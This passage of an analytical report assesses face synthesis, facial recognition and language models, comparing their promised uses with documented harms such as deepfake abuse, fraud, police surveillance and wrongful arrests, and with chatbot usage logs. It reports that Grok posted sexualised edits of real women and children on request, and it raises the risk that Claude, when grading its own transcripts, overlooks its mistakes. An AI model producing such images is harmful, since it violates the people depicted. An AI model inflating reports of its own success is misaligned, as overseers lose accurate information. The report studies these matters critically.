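The best-known company linked to these papers is Synthesia, based in London. Matthias Niessner, who worked on Face2Face, Deep Video Portraits and HeadOn, co-founded it in 2017. It began with film localisation, the use the researchers had promised, changing actors' mouths to fit translated dialogue, but grew by selling training videos to large companies. A customer types a script, chooses a synthetic presenter, and can later correct or translate the video without hiring a studio.

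Synthesia passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, after years of losses. Businesses find its videos worth paying for, presumably because filming is expensive and training material goes out of date, but revenue does not measure whether employees learn more from a synthetic presenter than from a page of text. Niessner connects the company to the Face2Face team, but Synthesia's presenters do not necessarily use Face2Face's method, which needs a human performer to supply the expressions.

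Counting only the promised benefits that were delivered would leave out the use of face synthesis in corporate training and documentaries. In *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), the director David France used digital faces to disguise people fleeing anti-gay persecution. Volunteers lent their faces, and the software preserved the expressions of the people it disguised.

Disguising witnesses in documentaries is among the most attractive uses of face synthesis, because it protects the person shown and the film tells the audience about the disguise. Film-makers could already hide a witness with blurring or shadow, so synthesis mainly helps by letting viewers see emotion, such as when the witness hesitates or cries. But few people need this, and a documentary team could use restricted software that is never released to the public.

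### The harms, and the software behind them

An intimate deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without their consent. Both the abuse and the word "deepfake" date from late 2017. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) recounts that a Reddit user with that name released face-swapped videos, mostly pornography showing celebrities. The user made them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a face into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on two people can rebuild the first person's expression with the second person's face. The technique differed from Face2Face's three-dimensional model and ran on a home computer.

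The victims soon included people who were not famous. Raza describes a wave of abuse in South Korea in August 2024 that affected more than 500 schools and in which over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Much of the material circulated in encrypted group chats. Raza writes of thousands of victims, though the headline of one news report cited for the case puts the education ministry's count at 799 students and 31 teachers. Official counts probably miss many victims, since some never learn of the images and others do not report them.

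In January 2026 the abuse moved onto X, a major social network, where users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in ordinary photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. Users needed no technical skill or hidden website, because the tool was available directly beneath the photograph. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

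The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the rate almost tripled. Raza cites the charity's figures for videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. These figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on how hard the analysts looked, and the 260-fold growth in videos starts from a very small number. Still, extra searching alone could not plausibly explain an increase this large. All of the images are abuse material, but some show no identifiable child, so the totals are not counts of intimate deepfakes.

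Fraud is the other large category of abuse. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup approved transfers of $25 million after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. This was in effect a criminal use of telepresence. Raza adds that scams against families, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, make up more of the reported incidents. Total losses are uncertain because the FBI's older statistics mix voice-clone fraud with other kinds of business fraud.

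Several kinds of software lie behind these harms.

| Harm | Software mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Sexual videos of celebrities from 2017 | Face-swapping |
| Sexual images of classmates and acquaintances | Face-swapping and image-editing tools |
| The Grok images | A general image generator |
| AI-generated child abuse images and videos | Mostly general image and video generators |
| The Arup video call | Face synthesis with voice cloning |
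| Phone calls from a false relative | Voice cloning alone |

Reenactment software changes a face in a video and cannot undress anyone, so it would be wrong to blame Face2Face for the Grok images or for most of the images that the Internet Watch Foundation counted. By the same standard, anyone who excludes image generators and voice cloning from the harms must also exclude YouTube's dubbed soundtracks from the benefits. That leaves synthetic presenters, some film work and headset avatars as the main benefits, and face-swapped pornography and impersonation on video calls as the main harms.

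The benefits and harms fall on different people. A company that uses a synthetic presenter saves money on filming, while a teenager whose classmates circulate a fake sexual video of her suffers a serious harm she had no way to avoid. We have no common unit for comparing the two, and the number of victims is too uncertain to calculate a total. But most of the documented benefits are savings and conveniences, while many of the documented harms are severe. The strongest exception among the benefits is protecting witnesses, and very few people need to use the technology for that.

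The technologies are also becoming less distinct. A single general-purpose generator can now edit photographs, animate them and add speech, so newer cases will be harder to assign to any one of them. Researchers also borrow methods from other areas, as Xu and colleagues did when they applied diffusion to facial movement. A reenactment paper may therefore have contributed a little to tools, both beneficial and harmful, that its authors did not foresee.

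### The political deepfakes that people feared

When Face2Face appeared, the obvious worry was a forged video of a politician, and its demonstrations encouraged that worry by animating clips of Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described deepfakes as a threat to privacy, democracy and national security in an influential article. By 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years.

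Raza argues that researchers who build detection software prepared for this threat and neglected the threats that did occur. To measure where their effort went, Raza collected 13,159 records from a database of academic papers and removed those that were off-topic, low-quality or rarely cited, which left 3,124. Raza then kept only papers from major venues and preprints with at least five citations, for a final set of 438 from 2017 to 2025.

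A program then searched each title and abstract for weighted keywords and assigned the paper to the category with the highest score. It put 49 papers, including surveys and work on watermarks, in a residual category. Of the 389 that addressed a named threat, 276 (71%) were about face-swapped or talking-head videos of public figures, and 111 (29%) about synthetic voices. One paper was about intimate images of private people, and one was about material spread through messaging apps. None was about live detection during a call.

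Raza did not check the program's labels against a sample sorted by hand, which is a serious omission. As a partial safeguard, the program resolved ties in favour of the neglected categories and against Raza's thesis. Raza also estimates that if all the doubtful labels were wrong in the direction that helps the argument, the public-figure share would fall to roughly half, and the broad pattern would still hold. The search also found few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where researchers may be more likely to study victims and platforms.

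The name of the largest category, "public-figure" video, is also a problem, because Raza's definition includes actors and covers any paper that uses one of the standard face-forgery datasets. Raza lists ten such datasets but describes only two as showing public figures or celebrities. Several others show actors, some of them paid to take part. The 71% is therefore better read as the share of research on manipulated faces in general. Many of the researchers may have had no politician in mind and used the data that was available.

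This weakens the claim that fear of election fakes directed the whole field, but the field still neglected intimate images. Raza gives a good reason for that neglect. Researchers can share videos of consenting actors but not intimate images of victims, and the law forbids them to collect child abuse material at all. Reviewers' preference for scores on familiar datasets adds to the problem. A detector trained on actors might still help other victims, but Raza found no paper in the set that tested one on intimate images, live calls or messaging apps.

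Raza concludes that no documented case from 2024 shows a deepfake video deciding a national result, despite votes in the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion about AI and elections. People who confidently predicted a catastrophe were wrong about 2024.

There were smaller incidents, and Raza discusses the ones that are awkward for the claim. In Indonesia, a campaign video recreated the dead dictator Suharto. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka circulated in September 2023, during the mandatory media silence before the vote. In New Hampshire, voters received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice. Raza sets the Slovak case aside because it was audio, and limits the claim to video, arguing that detection researchers had mostly prepared for video.

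That is a poor way to judge the fear itself, though it is a fair way to judge the researchers' priorities. A voter who believes a forged recording has been deceived just as much as one who believes a forged video. It is also very hard to show that a fake decided an election, since any result has many causes and nobody can rerun the vote without the fake. A forgery could mislead thousands of people and leave no proof that it changed the outcome. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that political fakes appeared, mostly on a modest scale, and that their effect on votes is unknown. Generators have also improved a great deal since 2024.

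Raza finds little support for the idea that the catastrophe failed to arrive because people prepared for it. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the known fakes, and investigators traced the Biden calls with the help of a subpoena. Where detection software was used, it generally confirmed what people already suspected. The platforms' public reports do not show that they used deepfake detectors widely enough to protect several national elections. This is evidence against detection software as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that public warnings made voters and journalists more suspicious.

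Detecting fakes was one of the promised benefits of face synthesis. The Washington team suggested it in 2017, and Thies and Niessner later helped create FaceForensics++, which became a standard dataset for testing detectors. Other researchers have used it heavily, so the promise did have a real result. But Raza reports that detectors lose much of their accuracy even when applied to a different face-forgery dataset. Raza also found no published record of detection software stopping a dangerous fake.

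## Facial recognition: promised uses, patents and police records

Facial recognition compares images of faces, unlike face synthesis, which generates them. Engineers train a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people do not. The software scores how similar two lists are, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more of the people it should recognise.

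The comparison has two main uses. In verification, the software checks whether someone is who they claim to be, for example whether the person holding a phone is its owner. In identification, it searches a list of people for a match to an unknown face. Defenders of facial recognition often mention both together, which makes the speed of passport gates seem like an argument for cameras on a high street.

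Success at verification is weak evidence for identification, because a search involves many comparisons and each can produce a false match. Apple says the chance that a random stranger could unlock somebody's iPhone by face is less than one in a million. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition in London, shows that cameras scanned about 3 million faces in the first half of 2026 and compared them with a watchlist of roughly 17,500 people, which amounts to over 50 billion comparisons. At one false match per million, the cameras would have raised more than 50,000 false alerts. They raised only ten false alerts because the police use different software with a much stricter threshold.

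### What researchers and companies promised

Much of this research was originally meant to help the state identify people. The US Department of Defense ran its Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET, from 1993 to 1997. Its managers wanted to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff do their jobs. They collected 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people so that researchers could test their software on the same faces. Finding suspects with police cameras is therefore a promised use of FERET's research.

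The promises grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within two weeks, the company Visionics published *Protecting Civilization from the Faces of Terror*, a paper promoting facial recognition for airports. Boston's Logan airport tested such systems in 2002, with volunteers standing in for terrorists, and the software missed them 96 times out of 249. Police in Tampa, Florida, began using Visionics software with street cameras in 2001 and dropped it two years later, after it had led to no arrests. Even accurate software could identify only people whose photographs were already on a watchlist.

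In 2014 researchers at Facebook presented DeepFace, a network trained on 4.4 million photographs. It correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person 97.35% of the time, slightly less often than people did. The researchers wrote in their introduction that facial recognition had far-reaching social implications, and that the gap between machines and people had so far been a buffer against having to deal with them. Their network narrowed that gap, but they did not discuss the implications further.

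DeepFace was scored on verification, but Facebook used facial recognition for identification, suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs. This is easier than picking someone out of a city's whole population because the software can focus on the user's friends. Facebook later offered to tell people when someone else posted a picture of them. By November 2021, more than a third of its daily users had turned facial recognition on. That month its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

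Facial recognition did become more accurate, as promised. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial software, reported in 2018 that the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% for the best program in 2014. The photographs were mostly good-quality portraits, and it is harder to identify someone walking past a camera in poor light.

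### Phones and border gates

The promises about verification have held up best. Apple introduced face unlocking in 2017, and it is now an ordinary feature of phones. Phone owners use it many times a day by choice, and can type a passcode when it fails. Each use offers a small benefit over a fingerprint or a passcode, but a very large number of people get it.

For most travellers, the benefit of facial recognition at border gates is a shorter queue, but the gates also catch impostors. US Customs and Border Protection reported in 2023 that it had used facial comparison on more than 300 million travellers and stopped more than 1,800 people who were using someone else's documents, or about six per million. Officers checking passports by eye would presumably have caught some of them anyway, so the technology's added benefit is smaller than the count suggests.

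Neither use requires searching a crowd. A phone needs data only on its owner's face, which Apple keeps on the device. However, the same kind of network produces the numbers for both verification and identification, so research that makes phones more reliable probably helps street cameras too. The benefits of phone unlocking are a fair argument for the research but not for street cameras, because people could still unlock their phones if the police took the cameras down.

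### Missing children

Companies have often defended facial recognition by citing its use in finding missing children and trafficking victims. When Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in June 2020, it still allowed organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children to use it. Amazon said these organisations used the software to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. Investigators at such organisations also search adverts, phone numbers and other records, so the number of children rescued doesn't show how many the software found.

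The best-known figure comes from Delhi, where police reported in April 2018 that trial software had compared about 45,000 children in care homes with photographs of missing children and recognised 2,930 of them in four days. News media around the world reported this as nearly 3,000 children found.

In August 2018 the Delhi police told the Delhi High Court that the software's accuracy was 2%. By 2019 the reported accuracy had fallen to 1% or less, and India's Ministry of Women and Child Development told the court that the software could not tell boys from girls.

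These figures are not directly comparable. An accuracy of 2% could mean that 2% of missing children produced a match, or that 2% of the matches were correct, and the second would be much worse. In either case, 2,930 is the number of matches, and someone would have to confirm each child's identity and trace the family before counting them as children found. Young children are also unusually hard to match from photographs, because their faces change quickly and the picture may be years old.

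Some of those 2,930 matches may well have returned children to their parents, an enormous benefit to those families. But the children in the trial were already in care homes, where staff could ask their names and compare records by hand. The software searched faster than overworked officials could, which is valuable but does not require cameras in the street.

Delhi police first acquired facial recognition software to look for missing children, but they soon found other uses for it. The Indian Express reported in December 2019 that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally for people they had filmed at protests. In March 2020 India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people involved in that year's Delhi riots. Some were presumably guilty of serious violence, but a judge or voter who had accepted the software for finding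 missing children had not agreed to these other uses.

### Descriptions for blind people

Blind people can use facial recognition to learn who is in front of them. Facebook used it to add names to its automatic picture descriptions. When Meta ended facial recognition in 2021, it said these descriptions named people in about 4% of photos. The names helped some blind users, but they were a small part of what the system did, and it held data on over a billion faces.

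The argument came up again with smart glasses. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people they looked at, and that the company had considered offering it first to people at a conference for the blind. The report is evidence of the plan but doesn't show how many blind people benefited from it. Glasses that name only the wearer's friends, with their permission, would provide most of the benefit. Recognising strangers would be useful to a stalker but would add comparatively little for a blind person who wants to know which colleague has come into the room.

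### From research papers to surveillance patents

Critics suspect that researchers in computer vision (software that interprets images) have mainly helped to build surveillance. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tested this in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), using over 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and over 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a later version in 2025. The team included Abeba Birhane, who had also led the count of social needs in machine learning papers.

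The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and recorded what each was designed to extract data about.

| Main target of the technology | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, for example people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces that people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
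| Total extracting data about people | 90% | 86% |

Only 1% of the 200 documents dealt solely with non-human data. Another 11% used generic words such as "images" or "objects" without stating whether these included people. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, quotes her as saying that "object" has become a normal umbrella term that often means people. Searching for privacy problems with words like "face" would therefore miss some of the relevant research.

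Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents in the full collection for words that indicate surveillance and found them in more than 11,000. Patents cited 664 of the conference's papers from the 1990s, and half of these papers were linked to a surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79%. The number of papers linked to surveillance therefore rose from about 330 to about 1,840, the fivefold increase that the researchers emphasise.

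Most of that increase comes from a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers that patents cite. The share of those papers linked to surveillance also rose substantially, by a little over half. That share is much higher than the share of patents, which is just under half. This is unsurprising, because a paper cited by many patents has many chances to be linked to one that contains a surveillance word.

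Kalluri and colleagues also argue against blaming a few bad institutions. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT head Trinity College Dublin's list, but across the field, most of an institution's papers that are cited by patents are linked to surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues relied on uses described in the papers and patents themselves. This answers the common defence that outsiders misused harmless work, at least where a paper names the use. The answer is weaker where only a later patent names it, because the paper's researchers may not have known about that use.

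The main objection is that Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance too broadly, as any gathering of, or attention to, data that can be connected to other people. Under this definition, software that recognises a chair in an office counts as extracting data about a human space, and a car that brakes for pedestrians counts as extracting data about human bodies. Excluding human spaces and the "other" category lowers the shares to 71% of papers and 65% of patents, but these figures still include pedestrian detection.

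The researchers reply that just the possibility of monitoring can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. This is much more true of a camera outside a mosque or a union office than of one used to control a car's brakes. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) distinguishes a neutral definition of surveillance, which covers any attention to people's data, from a negative one that requires actual or potential harm, coercion or control. Kalluri and colleagues measure something close to the neutral kind but draw conclusions about the negative kind. Their figures show that computer vision is largely about people, but not how much of it harms them.

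A patent is also weak evidence of use, because its owner can stop others from using an invention without ever building it. Lawyers list many possible uses because a broad patent is worth more, and they may cite a paper as background even if the inventors didn't rely on it. On the outcome ladder, a patent is below even a product with a few hundred customers. Kalluri and colleagues still have a good reason to use patents, because surveillance companies tend to hide what they sell. Garcia and Katirai likewise say that tracing research to particular products is often impossible without a whistleblower.

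Of 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored three leading vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, 44% had documented ties to military or surveillance work, and about 30% of these did not disclose them. Sponsorship shows who has an interest in the field. But a large company may sponsor a conference for reasons unrelated to the cameras it sells, so sponsorship is no better evidence than a patent of what the technology did.

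### Live facial recognition in London

The police in London keep unusually detailed records. Their facial recognition cameras scan everyone who passes and compare each face with a watchlist. When a face scores above the match threshold, officers look at the match and decide whether to stop the person. The force deletes the face data of people who do not match.

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual summary, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports that the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that the police deployed the cameras 203 times and received 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false.

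The number of arrests per million faces allows comparison with other deployments. The figures for early 2026 are totals from the force's log. The Croydon figures, for a deployment in which police fixed cameras to street furniture for six months, come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. Statewatch's *England* (2026) gives the Essex figures, and Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026) gives those for the transport police.

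| Police force and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 320 at most |
| Metropolitan Police, January to June 2026 | About 3 million | 825 | About 275 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 370 at most |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 53 |
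| British Transport Police trial in London, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

The face counts are estimates, and someone who passes a camera twice counts twice, so these are not rates per person, but the differences are still large enough to matter. A force that buys the same cameras as London cannot assume it will get the same results, because the watchlist, the place and the number of officers ready to make a stop probably matter at least as much as the cameras. Within London, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 41,000 faces on 12 February 2026 and led to two arrests, while cameras in Brixton scanned slightly fewer on 14 May and led to 15.

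FERET's promise to help police find people has come true in London. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reported that the live cameras had helped officers arrest about 2,500 people between the start of 2024 and May 2026. Of those arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by courts, 347 were wanted by the force itself, and 85 had broken conditions such as those a court imposes on sex offenders. Some people presumably belong in two of these groups. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

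The number of arrests may include people whom officers would have caught without the cameras. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 had been wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman, and ordinary policing had evidently failed to find him. But someone who had missed a court date a month earlier might have been caught at the next traffic stop. The force says only that the people arrested "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large". It would help to know how long each person had been wanted and how many similar people officers found without the cameras.

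Not every arrest leads to a charge. Biometric Update's *London police mark 1K arrests through live facial recognition* reported that 773 people had been charged or cautioned by the time the total number of arrests since the start of 2024 passed 1,000, though some of the other cases may still have been open. These figures don't show whether the arrests lower crime, which would require a comparison with places that lack the cameras.

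The force also claimed, on weaker evidence, that the cameras were helping to increase trust. It cited the fact that 74% of Londoners now trusted the police, but many things affect trust in the police, and a single percentage cannot show that the cameras raised it.

The US evidence is much thinner. Slobogin and Brayne (2022), in *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, found that most information about how well facial recognition works for police was anecdotal. Florida officials reported 4,600 searches a month, of which only a small percentage opened up a case with an unknown suspect, and in California the technology apparently led to one arrest in four years. Police logged only some successes and no negative results, so nobody could calculate a success rate. London's log is much better, but it cannot show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

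### False alerts and wrongful arrests

The Metropolitan Police gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, or ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces. This rate measures how likely a passerby is to be wrongly flagged. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was ten in 2,077, or about one in 200.

That is a large improvement. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the cameras, calculated that about 85% of the force's matches were false in an earlier period that began with its first deployments. The group also saw officers let people go after an alert and then sometimes record the match as correct without checking. The 2026 log lists confirmed and unconfirmed alerts separately, which partly addresses this complaint.

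Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time. If 40% were, the figure would be about 1%. About 13.5% of Londoners described themselves as Black in the 2021 census, though the share is higher in many of the places where the police put the cameras.

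Biased software could explain the imbalance, but so could the makeup of the watchlist. A false alert usually happens because a passer-by resembles someone on the list, so a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate with every face. Independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory found the software balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the police use. If that finding is right, better software alone may not remove the imbalance.

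The Metropolitan Police says that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert from its live cameras. Six of the ten people were stopped, each for under five minutes. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, called his stop "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and Big Brother Watch took the force to court and lost. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* presents the ruling as proof that the technology works, but the judges ruled only on whether the policy was lawful.

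SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Big Brother Watch has cited a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. His arrest need not contradict the force's statement, which covers only live cameras, because British police also run retrospective searches that compare a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs.

Retrospective searches led to the best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. In Robert Williams's case, Detroit police searched with a poor image of a shoplifter, and the software suggested an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording then picked him out of a set of photographs. Software that searches millions of people will nearly always find someone who looks similar, and a witness shown that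 person's picture may sincerely make the same mistake.

The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, and more have come to light since. The count is a minimum because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, since the number of searches police made is unknown. Most of the people arrested were Black. NIST's tests, which Slobogin and Brayne summarise, had found that many programs produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, especially for African American women. In several cases a basic check of the suspect's alibi would have prevented the arrest, so careless police work deserves much of the blame.

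### Minorities and protesters

The gravest documented use of facial recognition against a minority is in China. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. The software sorted people by ethnicity without needing to know who they were, so this was neither verification nor identification. Many of the checks may have led to nothing. But the state was detaining Uyghurs in very large numbers and could use each check to decide whom to stop, and greater accuracy would not have made that use any better.

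Police in democracies have used facial recognition on protesters. The US Government Accountability Office found that six federal agencies had used it on images of the unrest, riots or protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The agencies said they were investigating crimes. People generally welcomed its use to find those who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, so opinions about it depend partly on whom it is used on.

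London's police first used live facial recognition for a protest on 16 May 2026, near a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The log shows 13,111 faces and three arrests. Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests* reported that all three people had failed to appear in court and that their arrests were not linked to either protest that day. The cameras thus had no measurable effect on the protest's safety. They may have deterred someone from committing an offence, but they may equally have deterred people from protesting, and the log does not include people who stayed at home.

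### Who benefited

Phone owners and travellers got what companies promised them, and the people who benefit from verification usually bear its small risks. They know that the software is scanning their faces, and in most cases they can use a passcode or see an officer instead.

The benefits and burdens of identification fall on different people. In London, the police and some victims of crime have gained a tool that finds hundreds of wanted people for every million faces scanned. Other passers-by gain whatever safety those arrests bring, but they are also checked without having asked to be. The burden is much heavier for people who look like someone on the police list, and for protesters and members of minorities in countries whose governments want to find them.

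The promises about missing children and blind people have the weakest track records, although they are the hardest to argue against. Both would be easy to test. Delhi's police could report how many of the 2,930 matched children went home, and a company selling glasses could publish how many blind customers use them to recognise people they know.

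## Language models: promised uses and usage records

Companies that sell language models publish usage figures, which are missing for Delhi's child searches and for smart glasses. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it can write whole pages by predicting one word after another. Further training on examples of good answers turns it into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Because people type their requests into these chatbots, we know far more about what they do with language models than with face synthesis, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

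### What the release documents promised

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening with a page of plausible text. The announcement lists four expected uses: writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation, and better speech recognition. It describes each in a few words and gives no date or estimate of how many people would benefit. OpenAI acknowledged that even on familiar topics only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. In a longer report that year, OpenAI added to the list of uses help with prose, poetry and programming, and the analysis of biases in datasets.

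*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The paper covers the benefits in one sentence, which mentions completing code and prose, correcting grammar, writing stories for games, improving search results and answering questions. It then discusses harms for several pages. The researchers explained that they did not necessarily think the harms were greater, but wanted to encourage work on reducing them. The average impact statement of 2020, by contrast, gave more attention to benefits than to harms.

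Neither document estimates how many people would use such models. The GPT-3 researchers warned that a model of that size was expensive and inconvenient to run, which might limit its practical use.

In November 2022, Meta's *Galactica* presented a language model for "automatically organizing science". According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised that the model could summarise research, solve maths problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days because users were appalled at how plausibly the model stated falsehoods. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* adds that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the reaction, and that anyone could still download the code.

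Meta should have been more careful, given its researchers' own test scores. Galactica solved 20.4% of the problems in a set of competition mathematics, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model, and scored 68.2% on a test of equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. It did much better than the models chosen for comparison, but a student who relied on it would still have got about four in five of the competition problems wrong.

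ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica and also invented facts, but OpenAI offered it as a general chatbot and did not promise that it would organise science. People now use general chatbots to summarise papers and write scientific code. The uses Meta advertised for Galactica are therefore largely available, but Galactica itself probably made almost no difference to that outcome.

### What people ask ChatGPT

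*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and academic colleagues, is probably the best public account of chatbot use. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed names and other personal details. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher saw the messages. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics, and the table shows how the approximate shares of five of them changed.

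| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming and mathematics | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

The number of writing requests more than tripled between July 2024 and July 2025, even though their share of messages fell by a third, because people sent more than five times as many messages overall. Most messages were not for work, which accounted for 47% of them in June 2024 and 27% a year later.

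In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text they had supplied. OpenAI's 2019 phrase "AI writing assistants" describes this use well. Most of the other uses OpenAI promised have also reached the third rung of the outcome ladder.

| Promised use | Where OpenAI or Meta named it | Rung reached by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
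| Writing aids and grammar help | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Widely used | About a quarter of ChatGPT messages in July 2025 |
| Dialogue agents | GPT-2 | Widely used | 700 million people a week used ChatGPT by July 2025 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | Widely used | Third most common of ChatGPT's five kinds of writing request |
| Speech recognition | GPT-2 | Widely used | People dictate messages and transcribe meetings, mostly with dedicated speech software |
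| Code completion | Later 2019 report, GPT-3 | Widely used | Programming is 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and many programmers use separate tools |
| Search and answering questions | GPT-3 | Widely used | About a quarter of ChatGPT messages seek information |
| Stories for games | GPT-3 | Available as a product | Games and role play make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages |
| Organising scientific knowledge | Galactica | Demonstrated, then withdrawn | Meta's demonstration lasted three days |

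This record is much better than face synthesis's, but the third rung doesn't mean that language models created all of this use. Google Translate already had more than 500 million users in 2016, before GPT-2 existed. Speech recognition was also improving independently, and a chat log can't show how much research on text contributed to it.

### The 2026 figures

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses, and the share for images and other media has risen slightly to 7.8%. OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. In the sample Chatterji and colleagues studied, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and the rest expressed a view or feeling. In the 2026 data, people are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished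 product at work as outside it.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026. It covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and excludes Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI acknowledges the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

Claude's users are different. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that coding was the top use in February 2026, at 35%. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used a classifier to sort conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the largest category at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

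The February figure of 35% for programming on Claude describes tasks, while the later figure of a sixth describes outputs and leaves out Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to which much of the coding has moved. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that programmers deserted Claude within months. The difference between Claude and ChatGPT also partly reflects their different products and customers, so neither company's log is representative of how people use language models in general.

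### How the logs are made

Classifiers have to infer what users want, and nobody asks the users whether the inference is right. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgements on a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. Anthropic used a similar method for its January 2026 report, asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude was (Anthropic, 2026). If Claude overlooked its own mistakes, its success ratings would be too high.

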